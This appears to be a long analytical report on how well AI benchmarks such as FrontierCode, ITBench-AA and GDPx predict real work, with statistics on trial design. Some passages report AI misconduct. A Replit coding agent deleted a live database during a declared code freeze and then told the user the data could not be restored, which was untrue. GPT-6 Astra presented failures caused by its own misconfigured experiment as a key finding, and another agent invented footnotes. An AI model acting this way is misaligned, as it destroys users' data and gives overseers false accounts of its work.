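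FrontierCode puts a model in an existing project, where it has to learn how the code works and make changes that fit. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another test of work on real repositories. In version 2.0, the model is also often expected to notice what the instructions leave out. For example, if they mention a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

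The quality control is unusually thorough. Each task writer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then checks that a good solution that differs from the reference passes. The writer also creates four solutions of varying quality to make sure the scores spread out properly. Lu and colleagues report a rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though this is Cognition's own estimate.

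These changes separate models of quite different ability that had looked almost equal on the older version. Eight models that scored between 44% and 55% on version 1.1 range from 18% to 46% on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 lost only 9 points, while Grok 4.7 lost 19 and Kimi K3 lost more than 26.

However, the benchmark's standard differs slightly from a real maintainer's. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says it often found problems in the merged code during its reviews. Maintainers evidently accept work that FrontierCode might reject, so a score of 46% doesn't mean that real projects would reject the other 54%.

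### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains its own models. It advertised SWE-2 with a FrontierCode score, and it opened the 2.0 announcement by arguing from its experience with Devin that software engineering by agents is far from solved. Such a company could favour its own products, even unintentionally, by defining good code as the kind they write.

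The published results show little sign that Cognition tuned SWE-2 too closely to the old tasks. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, but it led Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build it, by about 6 points on both versions. If SWE-2 had been overtuned, that lead should have shrunk on the new tasks.

Artificial Analysis also runs the tasks itself, and its results for the leaders are close to Cognition's. Opus 5.5 scores 46% in Artificial Analysis's runs and 45.5% in Cognition's, while GPT-6 Astra scores 42% and 42.8%. The results differ more for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores 28% in Artificial Analysis's runs and 19.3% in Cognition's. The two may have tested different releases of the model, or the difference may come from the harness. Artificial Analysis always uses Stirrup, while Cognition's version 1.1 results came from several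 harnesses, including Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Artificial Analysis uses the tasks and rubrics that Cognition supplies, so rerunning the test can't reveal a bias in them. A much better check would be to ask maintainers who had no part in the benchmark to review a sample of the models' changes without knowing how the changes scored.

### When maintainers read the code

METR (2026) did a review of that kind for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and reported in March that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. According to The Decoder, the review covered 296 AI-written changes and had four reviewers, who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

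Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR adjusted the results using a baseline of human-written changes. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, reports an average difference of 24 percentage points between the maintainers' verdicts and the benchmark scores. Some rejected changes had poor style or design, but others broke unrelated code or failed at their main task, even though they had passed the tests.

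If the halving applied evenly, a model that scored 60% would produce a mergeable change on about 30% of the tasks. That is a useful correction for anyone who reads a benchmark score as a success rate at work, but the agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so they are several generations behind Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also got no reviewer comments and no second attempt, which a human contributor would normally have. METR says the result doesn't establish a basic limit on what the agents can do.

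The fraction for today's models could therefore be more than half, but the reason for the gap remains. A maintainer has to consider everything a change might affect, while a test suite checks only the behaviour someone thought to test. Terminal-Bench is more likely than FrontierCode to miss problems this way because it has no quality checks beyond its tests.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

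Even code that a maintainer would merge may not save anyone time. A controlled trial is the best way to find out. In METR's first one, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected it to speed them up.

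That result is nearly a year and a half old, and the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The programmers were also working on code they knew extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The result is still a good warning against asking programmers to estimate how much time they save, but it is not a sound basis for predicting what a 2026 model will do.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. And when a developer had several agents running at once, it was hard to tell how long each task took.

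Some developers stayed out of the trial because they refused to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. If AI saved half of all developers 40% of their time and saved the others nothing, the average saving would be 20%. But if everyone in the first half stayed out of the trial, the measured saving would be zero.

Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion from February. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

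METR's latest follow-up, a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a language model's training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

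METR's test compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. It also uses only one task, whose results are unusually easy to measure, and which is more like the NetworkX problem in Terminal-Bench than a typical change to a shared project. Still, the design is very promising for buyers, most of whom have already decided to use AI and want to know which model to pay for. If METR repeated the test with several models and a dozen varied tasks, it could show whether a higher coding score means less human time. There is currently no good way to convert a 10-point lead on FrontierCode into hours saved.

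### What both tests leave out

Of the things the coding tests miss, review time has the strongest evidence behind it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, which let Chen and Stratton compare adopters with firms that hadn't yet adopted them. AI increased coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

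The effect can be large even when the coding gains are real. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. An agent reduces the writing to one hour of human time, but the review now takes two. The writing is four times faster, but the whole job drops from five hours to three, making it only about 1.7 times faster. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern: developers with AI write much more code but don't release correspondingly more software.

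A model that does well on FrontierCode probably needs less correction, and so less review, than one that does well only on Terminal-Bench. The study of firms can't confirm this because it doesn't compare models.

For the other omissions, the evidence is thinner.

| What is missing | The closest the tests come | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Changing requirements and feedback | Short instructions that leave things unsaid | Indirect, from METR's maintainer review |
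| Work with colleagues | Following a project's written conventions | Little |
| Large private codebases | Open-source projects | Little |
| Maintenance months later | Checks that anticipate future changes | Little |
| Security | Some security tasks | Some, from Cognition's own audit |

In both tests, the model gets its instructions once and then works alone. Real requirements change halfway through, often because someone sees the first version and realizes what they wanted. The lack of feedback could understate models' abilities, since many would correct a mistake once a reviewer pointed it out. It could also overstate the ability of a model that starts well but handles criticism badly, for instance by rewriting parts that were already right.

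Private codebases are probably the most important gap for large companies. The first version of FrontierCode drew on prominent projects such as Celery and Mattermost, whose code is public and very likely in most models' training data. Models may do worse than their scores suggest on code they were not trained on, such as a bank's thirty-year-old payment system, though the best model may still be the same. GDPx, a test on one employer's own work, comes closer to measuring performance on private code. The index also leaves out diagnosing failures in running systems, which Artificial Analysis tests separately.

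The coding tests cover security only in part. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches, and Terminal-Bench has security tasks. But when Cognition audited its own tasks, an AI agent found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that code is safe, and a rubric covers only the weaknesses its writers anticipated. A team that handles sensitive data needs a separate security review, whatever the model's score.

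Security tasks can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to skill. Some models refuse to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and the Coding Agent Index gives an attempt zero if a refusal ends it. The index includes the share of attempts blocked this way. A model with a blocked rate of 2% has lost at most 2 points to refusals.

Maintenance is the hardest thing for coding tests to measure because it happens over time. The LOG_WARNING check is an attempt to predict maintenance problems by penalising code that would cause trouble after a future change. It is not yet clear whether such predictions are right. Open-source projects could find out with little effort by checking the AI-written changes they merged six months ago and counting how many they have since had to rewrite or remove.

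## What a Kubernetes incident test shows that the index leaves out

After a team writes the software for a service, someone has to deploy it, configure the machines and networks it runs on, monitor it, and repair it when it breaks. Many companies do this infrastructure work with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines (a cluster) and restarts or moves them when something fails.

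Artificial Analysis runs ITBench-AA, a test of diagnosing Kubernetes incidents, but gives it no weight in the Intelligence Index. Apart from some system administration tasks in Terminal-Bench, hardly anything in the index tests whether a model can work out why a website has gone down.

### How ITBench-AA works

Artificial Analysis built the test with IBM from IBM's ITBench benchmark and launched it in May 2026. It has 59 incidents, 40 public and 19 private. Each is a snapshot of a broken cluster, with its alerts, events, logs, performance measurements and traces (records that follow a request from one program to the next), plus a map of how the programs depend on each other.

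The model gets three attempts at each incident and up to 100 turns per attempt. Its only tool for investigating is a shell, where it can read the files and run Python. At the end it writes a diagnosis listing the components that caused the incident, with reasons and evidence for each.

The diagnosis should leave out anything that failed only because something else did. For example, if a cluster has used up its memory quota, Kubernetes can't start new copies of a program, and the program slows down. The diagnosis should include the quota as a cause but not the slow program, which is a symptom.

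Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes how a model solved one of the public incidents, in which users of a demonstration web shop were getting errors. The model used the alerts to find when the trouble began, and the logs and traces to narrow it down to traffic reaching the frontend, the part of the site that users see. In the configuration files, it then found a network policy that blocked this traffic. The policy's name, "frontend-block-all-ports", described the problem more clearly than the names of most real misconfigurations do.

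The scoring rule is called precision at full recall. A diagnosis that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise:

score = true causes named / all components named

With two true causes, A and B, the rule works out like this:

| Components named | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 |
| A, B and one wrong component | 0.67 |
| A, B and two wrong components | 0.50 |
| Only A | 0 |

Missing a cause lowers the score much more than naming a component that isn't at fault, so a model can score higher on average by including fairly doubtful suspects. Suppose a model is sure of one cause and estimates a probability *q* that a second component is also to blame. If it names only the first, it scores 1 when the second isn't to blame and 0 when it is, for an average of 1 − *q*. If it names both, it scores 0.5 when the second isn't to blame and 1 when it is, for an average of 0.5 + 0.5*q*. Naming both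 is better whenever *q* is above one third. That threshold seems about right for incident work, because an engineer can usually rule out a wrong suspect faster than find a cause that nobody mentioned.

Two models with the same average score can still differ in how useful they are. On incidents with a single cause, a model that always names the true cause and one wrong component scores 50%. So does a model that is exactly right half the time and completely wrong the other half. An engineer on call would much prefer the first model, because its list always includes the true cause.

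According to Artificial Analysis, the LLM judge, GPT-5.5, only matches the names in the diagnosis to the official list, which treats some components as equivalent, such as a running copy of a program and the deployment that manages it. Nobody grades the reasons or the evidence, so a model that identifies the right component for the wrong reason gets full marks, even if its explanation would lead an engineer to the wrong repair.

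The model also gets instructions that set out six phases of investigation, from listing the files to building a chain of causes, and explain how to tell a cause from a symptom. Someone who, without giving this guidance, asks a model why the site is down might get a worse answer.

Models lose some points because of the way IBM staged the incidents. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) lists the controller of Chaos Mesh, a program that engineers use to break Kubernetes systems on purpose, as an example of a wrong extra component. In a sense, the controller did start the incident, and a model that names it has only traced the cause one step too far back. Few real outages start with a fault-injection tool, so this mistake would rarely matter in practice.

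### The results and the index ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, is second with 55.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 52.5%. The test has 59 incidents, which gives scores in this range a standard error of up to about 6.5 percentage points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

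No model had reached 50% at the launch in May. Artificial Analysis gave these scores, with costs for five of the eight models:

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Proprietary | 47% | $5.38 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Proprietary | 46% | |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Proprietary | 42% | |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 40% | $1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) | Proprietary | 40% | $1.70 |
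| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | Open | 38% | |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 37% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Proprietary | 30% | $2.23 |

Open-weight models did well for their price. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a small model, scored 7 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also from Google, at about a sixteenth of the cost. It scored 10 points less than Claude Opus 4.7, which cost 38 times as much. Its performance could matter to a company whose logs contain customers' data, because a model with 31 billion parameters can run on a single server inside the company.

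Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident, while GPT-5.5 averaged only 31. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigate too much tend to add symptoms and fault-injection tools to their lists. Models may also investigate longer because they can't find the cause. Very short investigations don't guarantee good answers either. GPT-6 Astra now has the lowest average, at 12.9 turns, but the next two are Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 mini, both run without reasoning.

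Astra's result shows most clearly that the ITBench-AA ranking differs from the index ranking. In September, Astra tied for first place on version 4.3 of the index with 53, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. On ITBench-AA, Sol is first and Astra isn't in the top three, so Sol leads Astra by at least 3.7 percentage points. A 3.7-point lead could be luck on a test this small, but the test gives no support for expecting Astra to be clearly better at diagnosing incidents, despite its higher index score.

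Four models have scores on both tests that can be put in order, using Sol to connect two versions of the index:

| Model | Weights | Index v4.1 | Index v4.3 | ITBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | | 53 | At most 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 59 | 47 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 55 | | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | | 38% |

If Astra comes second of the four on ITBench-AA, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.8. If it comes third, the correlation is 0.4, and if it comes last, −0.2. Without Astra, both tests rank the other three models in the same order, but there is a one-in-six probability of that happening by chance. So the comparison can't show how closely the index predicts skill at incident diagnosis. A useful estimate would need perhaps twenty models with both scores, all on the same version of the index.

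DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only open-weight model among the four, was 8 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on ITBench-AA and 8 points behind it on version 4.0 of the index in April. The units differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but these results give no sign that open-weight models are especially weak at infrastructure work.

A single ITBench-AA score has some of the same problems as the index. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, examined three other families of offline tests for finding the root causes of failures, running 16 methods on 11 systems. They point out that when a benchmark pools results from several applications, readers can't tell which applications the leading method is ahead on. ITBench-AA likewise combines network faults, failed software releases, exhausted quotas and overloaded database connections. A model could be excellent at diagnosing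 network faults but mediocre at diagnosing overloaded database connections. Because 40 of the incidents are public, a company can at least rerun the ones that resemble its own failures.

### What an offline snapshot can't test

ITBench-AA tests diagnosis but not repair, which is the risky part of the job. In the web shop incident, the obvious repair is to delete the network policy, but that would let an attacker back in if a security team had just added the policy to contain a break-in. A careful engineer would ask before deleting it, or at least save a copy first.

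The snapshot can't show whether a model would be that careful. The model works on saved files rather than a live system, so it has no release to roll back, nobody to ask for permission, and no way to do damage. It also has only what the monitoring recorded, whereas an engineer who suspects a program can restart it and watch what happens. The score therefore doesn't measure the harm a model might cause on a live system, and it may understate what the model could do there.

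Artificial Analysis has good reasons to test models offline. On a live cluster, the logs and timing vary from run to run, so two models would never be tested on exactly the same incident. Each model also makes 177 attempts, and on live systems each attempt would need a fresh cluster broken in the same way.

IBM's original ITBench (2025) used live Kubernetes environments, where an agent could try to fix the fault as well as find it. It also covered security compliance and control of cloud spending. The first release had 94 scenarios. In the original paper, agents built on the leading models of the time resolved 13.8% of the reliability scenarios, 25.2% of the compliance scenarios and none of the spending ones. Those models are now very old, and ITBench-AA uses different tasks and scoring, so the rise from 13.8% to 56.2% doesn't measure progress. Artificial Analysis and IBM plan to add compliance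 and spending tasks to ITBench-AA.

A newer benchmark, InfraBench, comes closer to what an operations team worries about. Its tasks cover four layers, from hardware to applications. It grades agents on whether they fix the problem, whether the repair lasts, whether conditions that must always hold still do, whether they clean up after themselves, and how much risk they take.

Several of InfraBench's public tasks run on clusters and involve faults that a snapshot could describe but a model could not repair from it. In an easy task, the agent has to restore power to a server. In a medium one, it has to remove a dead machine from a Cassandra database cluster, and in a hard one, it has to set up the Ceph storage system. The Cassandra task shows why the extra grading matters. Cassandra usually keeps several copies of its data on different machines, so if an agent removed a healthy machine by mistake,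 the database might still work normally but with fewer copies, and a test that only checked whether it answered would miss the mistake.

### Which tests notice damage

The Intelligence Index includes one test that penalises damage, AutomationBench-AA, where a model scores zero on any task in which it breaks a guardrail. The test's 5% weight is spread over 657 tasks, so each such zero lowers a model's index score by at most 0.008 points.

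EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a benchmark by the software company ServiceNow, checks for side effects more thoroughly, but it doesn't count toward the index. Its 1,117 tasks involve simulated company systems for IT support, customer service, human resources, email and other office work, and a model attempts each task three times. Artificial Analysis then inspects the final state of the database to check whether the agent reached the goal, kept the data consistent, followed the rules on permissions and process, and avoided unintended changes. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check.

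This design is good at catching an agent that does its job but breaks something else. Suppose an agent has to close a departing employee's account, and also closes the account of a colleague with the same surname. A test that checked only whether the departing employee's account was closed would pass the agent. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA could catch the mistake by checking the colleague's record.

Two features of the test limit what the result shows about risk. The agent receives only the tools that the task requires, which removes many chances to do harm. For example, it can't delete anything without a delete tool. An engineer's account at a real company often has far more access than any one job needs. The scoring also treats all failures alike, whether they waste a few minutes or could lose the company a customer. An agent that stops halfway and leaves everything intact gets zero, as does one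 that finishes the job but wipes a customer's history.

On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that stops halfway can earn partial credit. But once an agent has broken one guardrail, breaking ten more doesn't lower its score further.

### Rare errors and average success

An incident in July 2025 shows how little one can learn about the worst case from an average. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. A few days after he had praised the tool highly, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told it not to make changes without permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating customers'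 development databases from their live ones.

The models behind that agent are several generations old, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. But a benchmark would have counted the deletion as just one failed task. If the agent had completed 95 of 100 tasks and deleted the database on one of the other five, it would have scored 95%, the same as if it had failed all five harmlessly.

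A rare disaster can easily cost more than a higher average success rate saves. In an invented example, each successful task saves a company $50 and each disaster costs it $500,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Disasters | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks |
| Average saving per task | $45 | $40 |
| Average cost of disasters per task | $250 | $25 |
| Net result per task | −$205 | +$15 |

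Agent A would lead by 10 percentage points on a benchmark but lose the company a great deal of money. The benchmark probably wouldn't reveal this risk, because Agent A would have a 72% chance of finishing a 657-task test without a disaster.

Testing for rare events takes far more attempts than testing for average success. If an agent completes *n* independent attempts without a disaster, its true disaster rate could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as about:

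highest plausible rate = 3 / n

A clean run on AutomationBench-AA would therefore be consistent with a disaster rate as high as one in 219 tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has 3,351 attempts per model, which lowers the limit to one in 1,117. The real limit is higher, because the three attempts at each task aren't independent. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean attempts on tasks that gave the agent a realistic chance to do harm. Testers could find dangerous behaviour with fewer attempts by concentrating on situations where harm is more likely, such as a full disk with an unlabelled backup on it, but the results wouldn't show how often disasters happen in ordinary work.

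How much an agent can destroy also depends on its access, and a company can limit access much more easily than it can measure how often an agent will cause a disaster. Replit's change put a barrier between the development database and the live one. For incident work, a team can let an agent read logs and configuration files but not change anything, and leave the repair to an engineer. ITBench-AA tests almost exactly that job, so its offline design is much less of a weakness for such a team. The main remaining danger is that a tired engineer will carry out a repair based on a wrong diagnosis.

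## How top-ranked models did on an employer's own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also tests models on work its own staff do. In November 2026 it gave real tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the ECI. Fable 5.2 also led the Intelligence Index that month, and Astra took second place. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

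All six models failed, so that verdict doesn't rank them. Epoch ran a round in October with an earlier set of models, and it gives a better idea of how models fail and how close they come to passing.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

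Epoch graded the work with a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

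Some rubric items are much easier than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Two of the failures were very different. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow when designing a graphic, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

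An editor would notice the cluttered chart in seconds. Astra's false finding looks like a real result, so a reviewer would have to check the experiment's settings to discover the error. An employer can't tell from a rubric percentage which kind of mistake a model tends to make, even though a false finding takes far more work to catch.

The leading proprietary models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined work.

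Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test meant to track what models can't yet do, but it makes the models look worse. If Fable had scored 100% on the chart and all tasks counted equally, its average would have been about 68%. More importantly, the trial would have included a task that Epoch was willing to hand over.

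### How strict the standard is

Work marked "rejected or revised" ranges from a useless report to a good one with a mislabelled axis. Most people's first drafts get revised too. The October round therefore tests whether a model can do the job alone, and a model that fails may still save its user a lot of time.

An earlier experiment at Epoch AI came closer to testing a model as an assistant. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried three of his own tasks on last winter's models. One was to write an article he had already written himself. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, because colleagues comment on his own drafts. The model added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather start from scratch. That is a more serious failure than needing revision, because his feedback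 took time and produced nothing he wanted to use.

The other two tasks went no better. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with over forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the text of an article into a newsletter and then invented the footnotes. These systems are now several generations old, but Ho's results are still a useful warning about benchmarks, because GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, the office-work test that Artificial Analysis based GDPval-AA on.

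### Does the Intelligence Index predict the order?

For the top-ranked models, the results of Epoch's October trial agree fairly well with the index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in the trial, as they had in September on version 4.3 of the index, where both scored 53. Astra later scored at least two points higher than Fable on version 5. Two models are too few to establish much, but Epoch's results give no reason to think that either model's index score was wrong.

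When two models do equally good work, an employer can choose between them on cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. If that ratio also held for Epoch's work, Astra would have been the better buy.

The Remote Labor Index compares models on a wider range of jobs, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The table shows those shares next to the models' scores on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

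| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 6.3% |

The models rank in the same order on these projects as on the Intelligence Index, but the gaps between them are very different. Fable 5 scored 7% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Index but completed nearly twice as many projects to a professional standard. It still failed about five projects in six. A buyer could not have predicted either result from its Index score of 60 alone.

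### GDPx and its 206 tasks

GDPx, a benchmark from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, draws on many organisations' work instead of one employer's. SemiAnalysis and 14 specialised data partners made 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment, and AI research that improves AI itself.

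In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of frontier models should concentrate on work where a better model is worth the most, and they leave government and real estate out of GDPx. They think many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. GDPx is therefore less relevant to a firm with ordinary office work than to a chip designer or a hedge fund.

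The tasks are very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch on 1 November with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 12% at launch |

Astra and Fable 5.2 swapped places, as did Carbon and Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon scored 10.1% here, slightly less than Carbon, although Artificial Analysis considered it a small improvement on Carbon.

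None of these swaps is strong evidence against the index. Astra leads Fable by 2.9 percentage points, or about six of the 206 tasks if all tasks count equally. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 to 3.8 points, depending on how often the two models succeed on the same tasks. The two leaders' advantage over the Gemini models is more convincing.

Refusals also affect the scores. Fable 5.2 and Astra have safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and these sometimes stop the models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A model that could do 20% of the work in every field but refused everything in three of the 11 would average 14.5%. Kan and colleagues think refusals are probably why Neon leads in biology. They also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. A bank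 can reasonably prefer that ranking, but the first is the right one for a biotechnology company, because refusals would affect its work.

Although Astra leads overall, Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. The overall scores are public, but the breakdown by field is in the later part of the post, which SemiAnalysis labels as paid content. The criticism is plausible, because Lee found a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But the 206 tasks are split across 11 fields, an average of about 19 each, so at a 20% success rate the standard error of a field's score is about 9 percentage points. Astra also came close to the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a software team should try it on its own code before ruling it out.

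### What eleven tasks can establish

A small trial can disprove a general claim. Eleven failures at one research organisation are good evidence against the claim that the top models can now replace knowledge workers.

Estimating a success rate is much harder. If a model fails 11 tasks out of 11, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the 11 tasks are a random sample of the work, which they aren't, because Epoch removed a task that Fable could usually do.

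The 11 tasks cover five areas, so each area has only about two. Epoch's staff also do unusual work, since they study AI, publish most of their findings, and care a great deal about charts. An insurer that processes claims could easily get a different ranking, and the models would probably fail in different ways there.

### How to run a small trial

Ho picked tasks that he expected to be hard. That suited his purpose, but the three failures are weak evidence of how models would do on the rest of his work. To estimate how much of its work a model can do, a team could test it on every tenth job the team finished last quarter. It should leave out jobs whose results are online, because a model with internet access might find them. Each model should get the material a new colleague would get, and the team should write down what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the output.

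Testing models on live accounts and original files is also risky. While ChatGPT's agent was struggling with Ho's footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Using test accounts and copies of files removes most of that risk.

Graders shouldn't know which model produced which piece of work. Someone else can remove the names, put the files in the same format and shuffle them. Mixing in some work by employees is useful too. If the graders accept only 85% of the employees' work, a model that scores 70% is closer to the staff's level than it looks.

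Careless grading makes a trial much less informative. Suppose two models succeed on 60% and 70% of tasks, but graders give the wrong verdict on one piece in ten. The expected scores become 58% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting it takes over 60% more tasks. Having two people grade a sample independently would show how often they disagree.

Repeating each task shows whether a model succeeds reliably or only occasionally, but it doesn't replace testing more tasks. If the team has time for 150 attempts and mainly wants to compare two models, it's better to try 150 tasks once each than 50 tasks three times each.

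The graders should record how long they spend checking and fixing each piece, and whether they give up and start again. Those times are needed to calculate the cost of review. They can also distinguish between models with the same success rate, because a failed report that takes five minutes to fix is worth far more than one that takes two hours. Waiting time may matter as well. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 takes more than four minutes to produce its first token, and suggests saving it for overnight jobs.

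### Telling 60% from 70%

When two models attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them is roughly:

number of tasks = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

Here *d* is the difference between the two models' success rates, and *D* is the share of tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good models to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

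For success rates of 60% and 70%, the difference *d* is 0.1. If the two models' results on each task are independent, the share of tasks on which exactly one succeeds, *D*, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.46, and the trial needs 353 tasks. In practice both models tend to fail the same hard tasks, which lowers *D*.

| True success rates | Tasks on which only one model succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
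| 60% and 70% | 46% | 353 |
| 60% and 70% | 30% | 228 |
| 60% and 70% | 20% | 149 |
| 60% and 80% | 44% | 79 |
| 60% and 90% | 42% | 29 |

Detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 150 to 350 tasks, far more than most teams would want to grade by hand. With 11 tasks, the better model would fail to come out ahead about 40% of the time if the two models' results on each task were unrelated. Improvado, a marketing software company, compared GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on four everyday tasks. Even if one model had won all four, that would have been weak evidence that it was better, because two equally good models would produce such a sweep one time in eight.

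But a company can choose a model without meeting a scientific standard of proof. If it tried both models on 50 tasks and picked the winner, it would choose the 70% model about 83% of the time and the worse one about 12%, and the models would tie in the other 5% or so. When the scores are that close, the cheaper model is usually a sensible choice, unless its mistakes take longer to find.
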